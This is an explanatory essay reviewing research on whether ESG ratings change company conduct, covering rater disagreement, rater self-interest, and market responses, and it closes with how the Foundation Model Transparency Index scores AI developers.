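A written policy is in effect a promise, and a company that keeps it will eventually behave differently. In *Tilting the wrong firms?*, Bams and van der Kroft (2022) tested whether companies kept such promises. They sorted 169 items of Refinitiv's data on 7,232 companies from 2003 to 2020 into two scores. The "promised" score covered reports, policies, activities and targets. The "realized" score covered controversies and measured results, such as emissions and staff turnover.

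To avoid choosing weights for so many items, they ranked companies against others in the same industry and year. Company A outranks company B if it does at least as well on every item and better on at least one. A company's score depends on the number of companies it outranks minus the number that outrank it. If A has more policies than B but lacks one that B has, neither outranks the other.

Ratings rose with companies' promises but not with their results. A promised score one standard deviation higher went with a Refinitiv rating 0.33 standard deviations higher, while a realized score one standard deviation higher went with a rating 0.05 standard deviations lower. Ratings from MSCI and FTSE also rose with promises, and they either fell with results or had no detectable relationship to them. Looking only at the environment, Kathan, Utz and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *What you see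 is not what you get* that ESG ratings go up with how green a company's communication makes it appear and down with its real environmental performance.

Neither finding proves that managers set out to raise a score. A large company could have high promised scores and low realized ones without trying to influence a rater, because it employs people to write policies and journalists report more of its mistakes. Bams and van der Kroft adjust for size but acknowledge that they can't remove the problem completely.

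Bams and van der Kroft also compared each company's results with what it had promised in each of the previous 15 years. Overall, companies that had promised more went on to do worse, although they did follow through on waste water. Greenhouse gases were a partial exception. Promises made eight to 15 years earlier were associated with worse emissions scores, while those from the most recent five years were associated with slightly better ones, by 0.04 standard deviations.

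The same two researchers have since reached a different conclusion. In a new version with the same title, Bams and van der Kroft (2026) cover 9,130 companies up to 2022, with more than twice as many yearly observations as before. They now call the promises "aspirations" and find that companies with higher aspirations later improve. Companies fulfilled their aspirations for green investment about three times faster than their targets for cutting emissions.

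Both versions find that ratings reflect companies' stated plans much more than their past actions. This fits Cornaggia and Cornaggia's result that preparedness scores change most. But the 2022 claim that the promises are mostly empty is no longer very reliable. Both versions use the same database and divide it similarly, so whether the promises look empty seems to depend heavily on which companies and years the researchers include, or on exactly how they build the scores.

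### What managers tell interviewers

Statistics on scores can't show what managers were trying to do, so researchers have asked some of them. Kiesel and Schnitzler summarize two such studies. In one, from 2021, Clementino and Perkins interviewed people at 18 Italian companies and concluded that companies mainly improved their disclosure and did less about their performance. They sorted the responses into four types, which include resistance to the ratings as well as conformity, so some companies do not try to raise their scores at all.

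Slager and Gond's 2022 study drew on interviews covering 60 companies in several countries. Many of the companies were ambivalent. They felt pressure from investors and others to score well, but often responded with symbolic steps that changed their practices little. This behavior is more ordinary than deliberate deception. A sustainability manager may doubt that a questionnaire measures anything important but still fill it in carefully because somebody will ask about the score.

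Interviews are more useful for finding out how such decisions come about than how common they are. Eighteen companies in one country cannot represent all rated companies. Managers may also present themselves as more principled than they are, or blame the rater for a poor score.

### How slow real change can be

Defenders of ratings can answer that a new policy is often the first step in changing conduct. Bams and van der Kroft give the example of workplace safety, where a company first adopts a health and safety policy, later sets up a safety team or trains its staff, and only then has fewer accidents. Somebody who checked after a year would find a policy but no drop in injuries. A published policy may also be useful in itself, since employees or campaigners can point to it when the company doesn't follow it.

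The follow-up periods in the more sceptical studies are short by this standard. Cornaggia and Cornaggia counted incidents for one year and toxic releases for two. Kiesel and Schnitzler could observe carbon emissions for only a few years after the revision, and they suggest that companies just starting to report may need longer to reduce emissions. Much of a company's carbon comes from equipment that stays in use until it wears out.

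This defence works better for some kinds of conduct than for others. A company can start checking for leaks more often within weeks. If the companies that Sustainalytics rated had cheap fixes like that available, two years should have been enough for some of their effects to appear in the TRI. But a slightly higher weight may have given managers no reason to look for such fixes.

The 2026 results support the defence only in part. They show that companies with more policies and targets tend to improve later, but those companies had many reasons for adopting them. Some managers wanted to change how the company worked and wrote a policy as the first step. Others may have written one because a rater asked for it, and they have less reason to carry it out. The average can be positive even if the second group never carries out its policies. Cornaggia and Cornaggia isolate the part of a score that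 moved with the rater's weights, but they stop after two years. Bams and van der Kroft follow companies for 15 years but don't separate the policies that a rating prompted from the rest. A better test would take companies that adopted a policy just after a rater began to reward it and, five or ten years later, compare their conduct with that of similar companies whose raters never asked for one.

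## The case that raters disagree too much to discipline anyone

Managers who want a better rating first need to know which rater to satisfy. A large company may have half a dozen ESG ratings, some good and some bad. If so, it may feel little pressure to clean up its operations, or even to improve its disclosures.

### How much raters disagree

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ratings that KLD, MSCI, Moody's, Refinitiv, S&P Global and Sustainalytics gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters' scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that one score did nothing to predict the other. At the average correlation, one rater's scores account for only about 29% of the variation in another's (0.54² ≈ 0.29). Credit ratings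 from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99, but those agencies all estimate the chance of default, while ESG raters have no such common target.

A company in Sustainalytics' top 10% could score below average with another rater. In a draft of their study, Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon (2020) found only 15 companies that all six raters put in their top fifth. Perfect agreement would have produced about 184.

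Raters agreed somewhat more about the worst companies, which matters because poor ratings are the ones that should prompt improvement. All six put the same 23 companies in their bottom fifth, roughly the number expected if the correlations were between 0.7 and 0.8. But about seven in eight companies in any one rater's bottom fifth could cite another rater that placed them higher.

### Scope, measurement and weight

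Raters can disagree about which subjects to count (scope), how to assess each subject (measurement) and how much each should matter (weight). To separate these disagreements, Berg and colleagues collected all 709 indicators behind the six ratings, from 38 at Moody's to 282 at Refinitiv. They sorted the indicators into 64 categories, such as water or labour practices, and created a category whenever at least two raters had an indicator on the same subject. Indicators that only one rater used stayed in categories of their own.

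The researchers then averaged each rater's indicators within a category and estimated how much weight the rater gave to it. The resulting weighted sums reproduced the published ratings well, explaining between 79% and 99% of their variation. This made it possible to split the gap between any two ratings of a company into three parts:

Rating by A − rating by B = scope + measurement + weight

In the following invented example, 0 is the score of an average company:

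| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | +2 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.3 |
| Labour practices | +1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Lobbying | Not counted | None | −2 | 0.2 |
| Overall rating | +1.5 | | −0.6 | |

The gap is 2.1 points. Only B counts lobbying, which takes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points off its rating, so scope accounts for 0.4 points of the gap.

To isolate measurement, the researchers apply the same weights to both raters' scores. They estimate these weights from the data, but this example uses the midpoints, 0.4 for emissions and 0.5 for labour practices. Measurement then accounts for (2 − 1) × 0.4 + (1 − (−1)) × 0.5 = 1.4 points. Most of that comes from labour practices, which A might judge by employee turnover and B by lawsuits from employees.

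The remaining 0.3 points come from weight. A gives more weight to emissions, where both raters consider the company better than average.

The 2020 draft applies the method to Barrick Gold, a mining company that Refinitiv rated 0.52 standard deviations above average and KLD rated 1.10 below. Scope accounted for 0.41 standard deviations of the gap, measurement for 0.77 and weight for 0.42. Disagreement over how Barrick paid its executives accounted for about a third of the gap.

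Across all pairs of raters, measurement contributed 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight 6%. MSCI has a large influence on these averages. It scores how exposed each company is to an issue as well as how well the company manages it, and because no other rater has such exposure scores, they count as a difference in scope. Averaging the published figures for the ten pairs that do not include MSCI gives a different picture:

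| | Measurement | Scope | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 pairs | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Ten pairs without MSCI | 67% | 23% | 10% |

The split between scope and measurement also depends on how broad the categories are. If the researchers had matched only identical indicators, all of the disagreement would have counted as scope. With a broader set of categories from an accounting standards body, measurement's share rose to 60%. Under a different statistical method, scope was as important as measurement. Weight contributed little in every version.

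Differences in weight explain little of the disagreement, which weakens the case that ratings can discipline companies. If raters differed only in their weights, they would all reward the same improvement, though by different amounts. But a company that reduces staff turnover may get no credit from a rater that judges labour practices by lawsuits. Raters even disagree about simple facts. Whether the chief executive also chairs the board is a matter of public record, yet the correlation between raters on this was only 0.59. It was 0.30 for health and safety and 0.04 for taxes.

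### The rater effect

Some of the disagreement about measurement follows a pattern. A rater that gives a company a high score in one category tends to give it high scores in others too, even where other raters do not. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect. They detected it by checking how much better they could explain scores on individual categories once they allowed each rater to have its own general view of each company:

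| What the model allows for | Variation in scores explained |
|---|---|
| The company's overall level | 22% |
| The same, plus each rater's general view of the company | 38% |
| The company's overall level, plus its level in each category | 47% |
| All of these | 62% |

Adding the rater's general view explains another 15 or 16 percentage points of the variation, whether or not the model already accounts for companies doing better in some categories than in others.

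A second test measured how few categories are needed to predict a rater's overall score. At S&P Global, a tenth of the categories explained 75% of the variation in ratings, so most of the others added little information. At MSCI, a tenth explained only 13%.

The pattern may reflect bias. Raters often assign analysts to companies rather than to subjects, so an analyst who admires a company may read all of its evidence generously. The pattern could also arise without bias, because some raters refuse to give a good score on an item if the company leaves the question unanswered, and a company that ignores one question probably ignores others. In either case, a company might improve its rating more by making a good general impression or filling in the questionnaire than by fixing the problem on which it scored worst.

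### What disagreement does to incentives

When ratings differ, a company can advertise the best one. Suppose six raters assess a company whose true record is exactly average. Their errors are independent and their ratings have a correlation of 0.54, so each rating is the true record times √0.54 plus an error times √0.46. The largest of six random errors is on average 1.27 standard deviations above zero, so the company's best rating will be about √0.46 × 1.27 = 0.86 standard deviations above the mean, just inside the top fifth.

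But a company's worst rating will be as far below average as its best is above it, and campaigners can quote the worst one. Disagreement among raters therefore protects a company only if its audience hears about the good rating or stops paying attention to ratings.

Disagreement also makes the reward for improving less certain, but doesn't eliminate it. Kiesel and Schnitzler estimate that the companies that lost points in Refinitiv's 2020 revision later gained a little under half as much at S&P Global as they regained at Refinitiv. But much of the companies' effort went into reporting, and changes in conduct that raise a company's score with one rater may do less than better reporting to raise its score with another.

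*The Market for ESG Ratings*, by Azarmsa and Shapiro, models how raters decide what to investigate. An investor considering a project cares about two unrelated categories, such as pollution and working conditions. Each of two raters can concentrate on one category or divide its effort between the two. Suppose the project is good in both categories. If the raters specialize in different categories, the investor learns this for certain. If both divide their effort equally, each recognizes a good record in a given category only half the time. The chance that at least one rater recognizes it is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and the chance that the investor gets good news about both categories is 0.75² ≈ 0.56.

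An investor who insists on good news about both will then reject this good project 44% of the time. A company that expects this has less reason to spend money on becoming good. An earlier abstract of *The Market for ESG Ratings* likewise concludes that inaccurate ratings may lead companies to put too little effort into improving.

Raters may still divide their effort between the two categories, because an investor who insists on both has no use for a specialist's rating alone. A specialist therefore has little bargaining power over its fee. Companies make the problem worse when they exaggerate their achievements, because wary investors then demand good news on more subjects before they invest.

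In Azarmsa and Shapiro's model, the two raters disagree most when they specialize, which is also when investors learn the most. If one rater covers pollution and the other covers working conditions, a company that reduces its pollution improves only the first rating, but it still benefits because investors read both. Azarmsa and Shapiro conclude that disagreement is a poor measure of how well the market for ratings works.

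This defence works best for large investors, who buy several ratings and look at the separate categories. It does not help a customer or journalist who sees only one overall grade. It also applies mainly to disagreement over scope, and even there, the six raters that Berg and colleagues studied were hardly specialists, since all of them covered environmental, social and governance issues. The model also assumes that raters report their findings truthfully.

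### Whether more disclosure would bring raters together

*Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that raters tend to disagree more about companies that disclose more. If a company publishes nothing about workplace accidents, several raters may give it the same low score. Once it publishes figures, one rater may look at the number of deaths, another at days lost to injury, and a third at whether the company has a safety policy.

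Raters can also disagree about companies that disclose little. They rely more on industry norms when rating these companies, but they don't all assign a company to the same industry or compare it with the same peers. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) estimates that these different groupings explain 30% of industry-level differences in ESG scores. It finds especially large disagreement about private companies and those with complicated ownership, which tend to disclose less. Disclosure may therefore have different effects on different kinds of company, and a business that publishes more because of a poor rating can't be sure that its ratings will then agree.

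### Whether ratings are accurate

Raters could agree and still be wrong, so it also matters whether their ratings match companies' conduct. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) compared KLD's environmental ratings with companies' pollution and violations of environmental rules. KLD's "concerns" summarized past performance fairly well, and companies with more of them later polluted slightly more and broke the rules slightly more often. KLD's "strengths" did not accurately predict pollution or violations. KLD could have made better forecasts from information already public.

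The result offers some support for Chatterji and Toffel's study of newly rated companies, because the study counted a rating as poor only if it included a concern, and concerns are the more informative half of KLD's ratings. But the differences in later conduct were slight, so a company with a poor rating had some reason to think it was no worse than its competitors.

### Raters' own interests

A company can't shop around for a generous rater when investors pay for the ratings, as they do for most ESG ratings. But when a rating changes, investors whose funds follow it may have to buy or sell shares, and trading costs money. A rater that wants to keep its customers may therefore prefer ratings that rarely change.

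Florian Berg, Jess Cornaggia and two other researchers looked for this at MSCI, as MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) reports. MSCI analysts propose ratings, and a committee reviews certain cases, such as a change of two or more grades or a rating that the analyst thinks does not fit the company. The researchers used MSCI's published rules to reconstruct the scores that companies would have received from 2014 to 2022 without committee review, then compared these with the published scores.

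The published scores clustered just below the thresholds for higher grades and just above those for lower ones. The reconstructed scores did not, which suggests that the committees were keeping companies from changing grade. Of the 129,702 yearly company ratings that a committee reassessed, only 24.3% changed grade, and upgrades outnumbered downgrades by almost two to one.

If the researchers are right, MSCI's practice weakens the incentive to improve for companies near a grade boundary, where it should be strongest. A company just short of a better grade could do the extra work and still not get it, while one that had slipped could keep a grade it no longer deserved.

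MSCI (2026) rejects the study, saying that the researchers could not fully reproduce its scoring and ignored a 2020 change in its method. Errors in the reconstruction could create differences unrelated to committees, though it is less obvious why they would make the published scores cluster beside the thresholds. MSCI also says that it discloses committee adjustments and lets clients see the unadjusted scores, so a client could check the finding without reconstructing them.

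MSCI's other evidence is less persuasive. It says the scores of about 9,000 companies in April 2026 showed no clustering, but the study ends in 2022, and MSCI says it had dealt with past patterns by changing its method. MSCI also says that at least 25% of its ratings change every year, but nobody can tell whether 25% is low without knowing how many ratings should have changed.

The two sides also disagree about whether MSCI follows other raters. The researchers found that committees made larger adjustments when a new grade would have departed from a competitor's rating. Both raters could have been reacting to the same news, so the researchers tested this using a competitor's 2020 rewrite of its old ratings. MSCI's adjustments tracked the original ratings rather than the rewritten ones. But the original ratings may also have reflected the news of the day better than scores recalculated years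 later, so the test does not fully rule out a shared reaction to news. MSCI says its analysts have no access to competitors' scores.

Refinitiv's revision in 2020 changed old scores as well as new ones. A company that had worked towards a score under the old rules could later find that the database no longer showed it had ever achieved that score. Rewritten scores can also mislead researchers. In *Is ESG a Sideshow?*, Kräussl, Rauh and Stefanova (2025) built a record of ratings as they stood at the time and show that a researcher using a standard database with revised scores might wrongly conclude that higher ratings lead companies to accumulate assets.

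Some raters have other business that could influence their judgement. MSCI, for example, sells stock market indexes, including ESG indexes that select companies partly by their ratings. Klement, in *Yet another reason not to trust ESG*, describes research in which companies with higher share returns received better ratings from MSCI than from Refinitiv, although their underlying ESG data had not changed. An index provider benefits if its ESG indexes contain companies whose shares have done well, but the pattern alone can't show that MSCI rated these companies higher for that reason.

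Ownership may also affect ratings. Tang, Yan and Yao found in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* that a rater gave higher ratings to companies with which it shared large shareholders. Favouritism could explain this, although large investors may also choose better companies or push the ones they own to improve.

### The signal that ratings still carry

*ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* (Berg, Koelbel and colleagues, 2022) treats each rating as a useful but noisy measure of a company's true performance. The noise makes any real relationship look weaker than it is. If half of the variation in a rating is noise, for example, a standard regression will estimate the link between ESG performance and profits at half its true size.

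To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each rater's scores from those of other raters and used only the predictable part. The noise in one rating should not help to predict another, so what remains should mostly be signal. Across 1,297 companies from 2015 to 2020, the correlations between ratings averaged only 0.36, but ratings that were pure noise could not have predicted one another at all. The correction roughly doubled the estimated relationship between ESG performance and share returns (the median increase was a factor of 2.1).

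This shows that raters are responding to something in common, but it may not be conduct. If most raters reward well-written policies, as Bams and van der Kroft's results suggest, their ratings will predict each other and the correction will treat this shared preference as signal. The researchers test whether different sets of ratings give consistent answers, but they acknowledge that this test cannot detect an error that all the ratings share.

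The correction is also a tool for people who study hundreds of companies at once, and it does little for a manager with one good rating and one bad one who wants to know which to believe.

KLD's ratings were the most widely used of their kind when it extended its coverage, and many of the smaller companies it added had probably never had an ESG rating before. The fall in their reported emissions after poor ratings suggests that a single prominent rating can influence managers. It does not show whether the same rating would have worked if five others had contradicted it.

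### Standardizing ratings, and the EU's rules

In *The Signal in the Noise*, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against resolving the disagreement by making all raters use the same method. They argue that this would lock in an imperfect measure, discourage research into better ones and make ratings easier to manipulate. Most raters effectively add up weighted scores, so a company that knows the weights can already calculate how much more carbon dioxide it could emit without losing points if it appointed another woman to its board. With a single official formula, every company could make this calculation for every rating.

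They also point out that someone who worries most about climate change and someone who worries most about discrimination have good reason to want different ratings. The authors would instead standardize what companies disclose, so that raters argue about how to interpret the facts rather than about the facts themselves. If Christensen and colleagues are right, more disclosure could still increase disagreement, but common definitions might prevent some of it.

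The European Union has also chosen to let ESG raters use their own methods. Its 2024 regulation has applied since 2 July 2026. Raters that sell ratings in the EU need authorization from the European Securities and Markets Authority, though those based elsewhere have alternative routes. They must disclose their methods and manage conflicts of interest, and they cannot offer consulting, auditing or credit ratings from the same legal entity. Raters already active had until 2 November 2026 to apply, so it is too early to tell what difference the rules make.

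The regulation also calls for raters to publish separate environmental, social and governance ratings, or to disclose the weight of each if they combine them. This should make it clearer what a company has done well or badly, but it may also expose more disagreement among raters. In the 2014 data, the average correlation was 0.53 for environmental ratings, 0.42 for social ones and 0.30 for governance.

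## Whether a rating costs or earns a firm anything

A manager whose company has six conflicting ratings can ignore the ones that nobody important acts on. Investors are the most obvious ones to do so, since they buy most ESG ratings and can sell a company's shares. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) examines how shareholders, and then the company itself, respond after MSCI upgrades or downgrades the company. The 2023 draft covers 4,679 rating changes at 3,665 listed US companies between 2013 and 2020.

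### Which ratings funds follow

The researchers first asked which ratings matter to US share funds with an explicit ESG aim. They found these funds by searching names and strategies for words such as "green" and "sustain". They then compared how much of each company the funds owned with its scores from five raters:

| Rater | Extra ownership when the score is one standard deviation higher (hundredths of a percentage point) | The same, with all five raters in one model |
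|---|---|---|
| MSCI | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Sustainalytics | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| S&P Global | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Moody's | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| ISS | 1.7 | −0.2 |

Each of the five ratings was associated with higher ownership when tested alone, as expected if the raters partly agree. When all five were in the same model, only MSCI's rating had a detectable relationship with ownership.

If most ESG funds follow MSCI, a good grade from another rater does little to attract those funds to a company that MSCI grades poorly. That weakens the argument that disagreement among raters makes ratings powerless, at least for ESG funds.

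To see whether funds respond when the grade changes, the researchers estimated an equation of this form:

Ownership_it = Σ_j β_j Upgrade_i,t−j + Σ_j γ_j Downgrade_i,t−j + μ_i + θ_t + ε_it

Downgrade_i,t−j equals 1 if MSCI downgraded company i exactly j months before month t. μ_i and θ_t are company and month fixed effects. γ₁₂ is the change in ownership from the month before a downgrade to a year after it, relative to companies that were not downgraded. The equation also covers the 12 months before each rating change, and the estimates for those months show no sign that funds were already selling.

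ESG funds' holdings in a company were 13.1% lower two years after a downgrade than in the month before it, and 17.1% higher two years after an upgrade. The holdings changed gradually over that period, whereas a fund reacting to news about a company's profits would probably trade within days. The slow response is consistent with funds whose rules require a minimum rating and give managers several months to comply.

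Funds reacted no more strongly when the underlying score had moved a long way or when the company's own practices had changed a lot, which also fits this explanation. MSCI can downgrade a company because its competitors improved or because MSCI gave more weight to an issue, and funds appear to sell in those cases too.

But these funds are small. In September 2020 they held $71 billion of stock in companies worth $36 trillion, or about 0.2%. For a typical company worth $10 billion, the estimates imply that a year after a downgrade, ESG funds would hold about $480,000 less of its stock than they otherwise would, which is too little to worry most chief executives.

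### Whether the share price falls

The effect on share prices looks far more serious. In the year after a downgrade, companies' shares returned 2.37% less than expected, given each company's usual returns, the month, and characteristics such as size and debt. The shortfall reached 3.78% after 19 months. Upgrades had no detectable effect after a year, though a gain of 2.62% appeared after 22 months.

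For the same $10 billion company, a 2.37% fall is $237 million, about 500 times the change in ESG funds' holdings. Those funds seem unlikely to have caused it alone. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel acknowledge that other investors may also have responded to the ratings.

Bad news might explain part of the fall, because a scandal can lead MSCI to downgrade a company and investors to sell its shares. The results for fund ownership barely changed when the researchers accounted for major scandals. The 2023 draft reports no such check for returns, which scandals are more likely to affect.

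Other studies disagree about whether ratings affect returns at all. *Drawing Up the Bill* (Alves, Krueger and van Dijk, 2025) found very little relationship between the two, using scores from seven raters for 16,368 stocks in 48 countries from 2001 to 2020. A rating one standard deviation higher generally went with a difference in returns of less than 1% a year, and often much less.

A penalty could exist but be hard to detect in such data. When investors sell a poorly rated company, its share price falls, and later buyers can expect higher returns. Over many years the two effects may partly cancel. But Alves and colleagues also tested upgrades and downgrades separately and found no consistent relationship there either. Their study doesn't rule out an effect in one country or period, and the 2.37% comes from American companies in a period when ESG investing was growing quickly.

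Studies of the first month after a rating change conflict too. *ESG ratings in motion* reports abnormal returns of about 1% a month, positive after upgrades and negative after downgrades. Mirova's *Rating Changes Revisited* summarizes a replication by Cauthorn and colleagues, who corrected what they considered errors in an earlier study and found that its monthly effects disappeared. The replication's result is compatible with a slow fall over a year, but it gives managers little reason to worry about the immediate effect of a downgrade.

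Even a real price movement may not reflect investors' judgement of the company. Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon (2021), in *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance*, studied what happened when Sustainalytics reversed its rating scale so that a high number meant high risk. Prices moved mainly because small investors misread the new numbers, a mistake that companies could not correct by improving their conduct. Large institutions and short sellers took the other side of these investors' trades, and mutual funds did not detectably rebalance their holdings.

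Lenders may be a more important audience, since many companies borrow more often than they issue shares. In *Do Debt Investors Care about ESG Ratings?*, Steffen reports initial results from work with Kornelia Fabisik and Larissa Schaefer. They studied a rater's change of method that lowered many companies' ratings even though the companies had done nothing new. Loan spreads, the extra interest lenders demand above a benchmark rate, rose by about 12.5% at downgraded companies relative to the others, so a spread of 4 percentage points would become 4.5. However, these spreads are based on the prices at which investors resell existing loans, so a borrower would be affected only when it next needed money.

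The evidence on customers is less direct. *ESG News, Future Cash Flows, and Firm Value* (Krüger, Derrien and colleagues, 2025) found that financial analysts lower their profit forecasts after negative news about a company's environmental, social or governance record, largely because they expect lower sales. This suggests analysts think customers care about such incidents, but it does not show that customers would respond to a rating that summarizes those incidents.

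### What companies did after a rating change

ESG ratings may influence how companies finance themselves without changing how much they invest. A poor rating might reduce investment if it made raising money more expensive, but Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found no significant change in capital expenditure in the two years after an upgrade or a downgrade. Kräussl and colleagues also found no effect on capital spending, though companies with higher ESG scores later issued more shares and less debt. The environmental part of the score accounted for all of this shift.

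A company could also respond by improving the practices that MSCI grades. To test whether companies did, the researchers used MSCI's scores for how well a company manages each issue, which exclude the risks that come with its industry. They averaged these into environmental, social and governance scores from 0 to 10.

Environmental scores did not improve after downgrades, and social scores fell further. But in the 2023 draft, governance scores rose in the two years after a downgrade and slipped after an upgrade. The 2024 version keeps the conclusion that companies adjusted their practices only in governance.

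The researchers suggest that governance is the cheapest area to improve. A company can reorganize its board without rebuilding a plant, and ordinary shareholders may support the change even if they don't care about the environment. After an upgrade, managers may make less effort because the next grade is a long way off.

Mean reversion would also produce this pattern. Governance scores averaged 5.45 just before an upgrade and 6.19 just after it. If some of that rise was measurement error in the company's favour, the score would later fall even if the company changed nothing. Before downgrades, governance scores had been falling for a year, so some recovery would be unsurprising. Environmental scores did not rebound in the same way, which suggests that mean reversion is not the full explanation. But MSCI monitors governance events daily and typically reviews a company in depth only once a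 year, so governance scores may change more often than environmental ones.

These scores are also the rater's own opinions, and they feed into the rating whose effect they are supposed to measure. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel therefore caution that the evidence may not justify a causal reading, and describe the governance response as relatively small.

The environmental result is a problem for both sides of the argument about ratings management. On average, companies' environmental and social scores did not rise after a downgrade. They should have risen, even with no change at the factories, if companies routinely improved their policies on paper to recover a lost grade.

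### Why KLD's ratings may have had more effect

Chatterji and Toffel found that companies cut their toxic emissions after a poor first rating from KLD, but companies downgraded by MSCI showed no environmental improvement. The results may differ partly because the two studies test different events. KLD's expansion gave ratings to companies that had none, while the MSCI study compares companies whose grade changed with companies that mostly kept the grade they had.

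A company's first rating could matter more than a later change, such as a move from BBB to BB. A master's thesis from Copenhagen Business School, *A global event study of the announcement effect* (2025), found that share prices reacted to a company's first MSCI rating but not significantly to later changes. This is weak evidence, but it fits Sharkey and Bromley's finding that companies with better KLD ratings cut their emissions at least as much as those with poor ones. If managers respond to being watched, a study that compares only companies that are already rated will miss most of the effect.

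Managers also learn different things from the two ratings. A poor KLD rating pointed to an environmental concern, whereas an MSCI downgrade applies to the overall grade and might result from a board dispute or a competitor's progress. A downgrade over a board dispute gives a company no particular reason to reduce pollution, so averaging all downgrades together could hide a response among companies that MSCI marked down for pollution.

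Differences in measurement are harder to assess. Chatterji and Toffel used pounds of toxic chemicals, while Berg, Heeb and Kölbel used the rater's view of how well companies manage environmental issues. Replacing a solder bath more often reduces toxic emissions but may not change the rater's view. But the size of the KLD effect depends heavily on how the researchers treated companies with zero emissions, so the gap between the studies may be smaller than it looks. Checking what happens to toxic emissions after an MSCI downgrade could show how much of the gap comes from measurement.

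The gap of more than a decade between the periods explains less than one might expect. Companies may have already made the cheapest fixes by 2013, but far more money was invested according to ESG ratings by then, so a poor grade should have cost them more.

Regulation is a more plausible explanation. The KLD effect appeared only in highly regulated industries, whereas the MSCI sample covers all kinds of listed companies, including many with little pollution to regulate, so a strong response among a few hundred industrial companies might not show up in the average. This is a guess, because Berg, Heeb and Kölbel's 2023 draft does not split its results on practices by industry.

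The bad publicity behind some of KLD's poor ratings may also explain part of the fall in emissions. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel contrast their result with that of Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2022), who found large environmental improvements after negative press coverage.

The two studies give little support to the idea that investors make companies cleaner by trading on ratings. The MSCI study has the better evidence that investors respond to ratings, but it found no environmental improvement. The KLD study did find improvement, but it occurred where regulators were already watching.

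### When praise backfires

A company may also have reason to avoid a good rating. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos studied corporate charitable giving and some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s. They summarize the results in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. KLD credited a company with generous giving if it had consistently donated more than 1.5% of its pre-tax profits, measured over the previous three years, or had been notably generous in some other way.

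One of KLD's founders hoped that companies without its charitable-giving label would give more to earn it. A study of 379 companies found that those without the label did not noticeably respond, while those that received it cut their giving by about 25%, from an average of more than 2% of profits to about 1.5%. These figures come from BYU Marriott (2022), the business school where both researchers work.

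Lewis and Carlos offer two explanations. Most business leaders at the time believed that a company existed to make money for its shareholders, so managers of a firm labeled generous appeared to be giving away shareholders' money. Managers may also have disliked the extra scrutiny that comes with public praise.

The labelled companies had been giving more than the others for many years before KLD rated anyone. One unusually generous year can't explain that, so the researchers' case against mean reversion as an explanation is fairly convincing. It would not rule out some other pressure that began in the same years and fell mainly on the biggest givers.

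The figures are donations as a share of profit, so they also fall when profits rise and donations stay the same. But a general rise in profits should have lowered the share at unlabelled companies too, where it did not noticeably change.

The new average is suspiciously close to KLD's threshold of 1.5%. Perhaps some managers learned that this was enough to count as generous and saw no reason to give more. The average could combine companies that stopped just above the threshold to keep the label cheaply with others that dropped below it to lose the label. But companies already just below the threshold could have earned the label for very little money and do not seem to have tried, which is evidence against the idea that managers were trying to keep it cheaply.

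Financial analysts and institutional investors eventually penalized the companies with favourable ratings, but much more slowly than the companies cut their giving. Lewis and Carlos infer that many managers had anticipated the reaction. If so, analysts and investors can influence a company before they act, and a study that measures only investors' trades after a rating will miss some of the pressure.

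Praise can also cost a firm money when it places the firm near the bottom of a list. BYU Marriott's *Not making a top 100 corporate ranking is better than just making the cut* (2019) describes earlier research in which Lewis and Carlos compared companies that barely made the first "100 Best Corporate Citizens" list with companies that barely missed it. The two groups should have been almost identical otherwise. Those that made the list lost 1.3% of their market value on the day of the announcement relative to those that missed it, a median loss of $83 million. The researchers think that a company near the bottom of the list suffers from comparison with those above it, while an unlisted company can still describe itself however it likes. The result applies only near the cutoff, so companies at the top of the list may well have gained.

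The charity study suggests that a good rating can make a company's conduct worse if the people the company most depends on dislike the conduct that earned the rating. Lewis and Carlos don't expect the same fall in giving today, because attitudes to corporate philanthropy have changed, but they think praise could still backfire on issues that divide the public, such as immigration or the environment. AI safety could be another such issue if a developer's investors take a high grade as a sign that the developer is moving too slowly.

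## Whether the transparency index made AI developers disclose more

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) has scored AI developers three times. The average was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025. When Stanford HAI announced the first edition, Rishi Bommasani hoped that comparison with their competitors would motivate companies to become more transparent.

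The average scores suggest that the index made AI developers disclose more for a few months and then stopped having that effect, but the scores are hard to compare across editions. The researchers changed how they collected information before the second edition and changed most of the questions before the third. They also scored a different set of companies each time.

### How a developer earns a point

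Each edition scores one "flagship" model per developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the first two editions, 32 of these covered what goes into building a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 33 covered the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 35 covered its distribution and use.

Under Stanford CRFM's 2023 rules, a developer earned the point for carbon emissions by stating how much carbon dioxide it had emitted in building the model, to at least one significant figure (such as "500 tons"). The point for model size required the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, to the same precision. Only two of the ten developers earned each point. A developer can also earn some points by disclosing that it does nothing. For example, if it reports taking no steps to deal with personal information in its training data, it gets the point for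 disclosing its privacy measures.

Two researchers score every indicator separately and then settle their disagreements. They agreed on about 85% of decisions in the first two editions and 89% in the third. Developers see their scores before publication and can contest them, and eight of the ten contested theirs in 2023.

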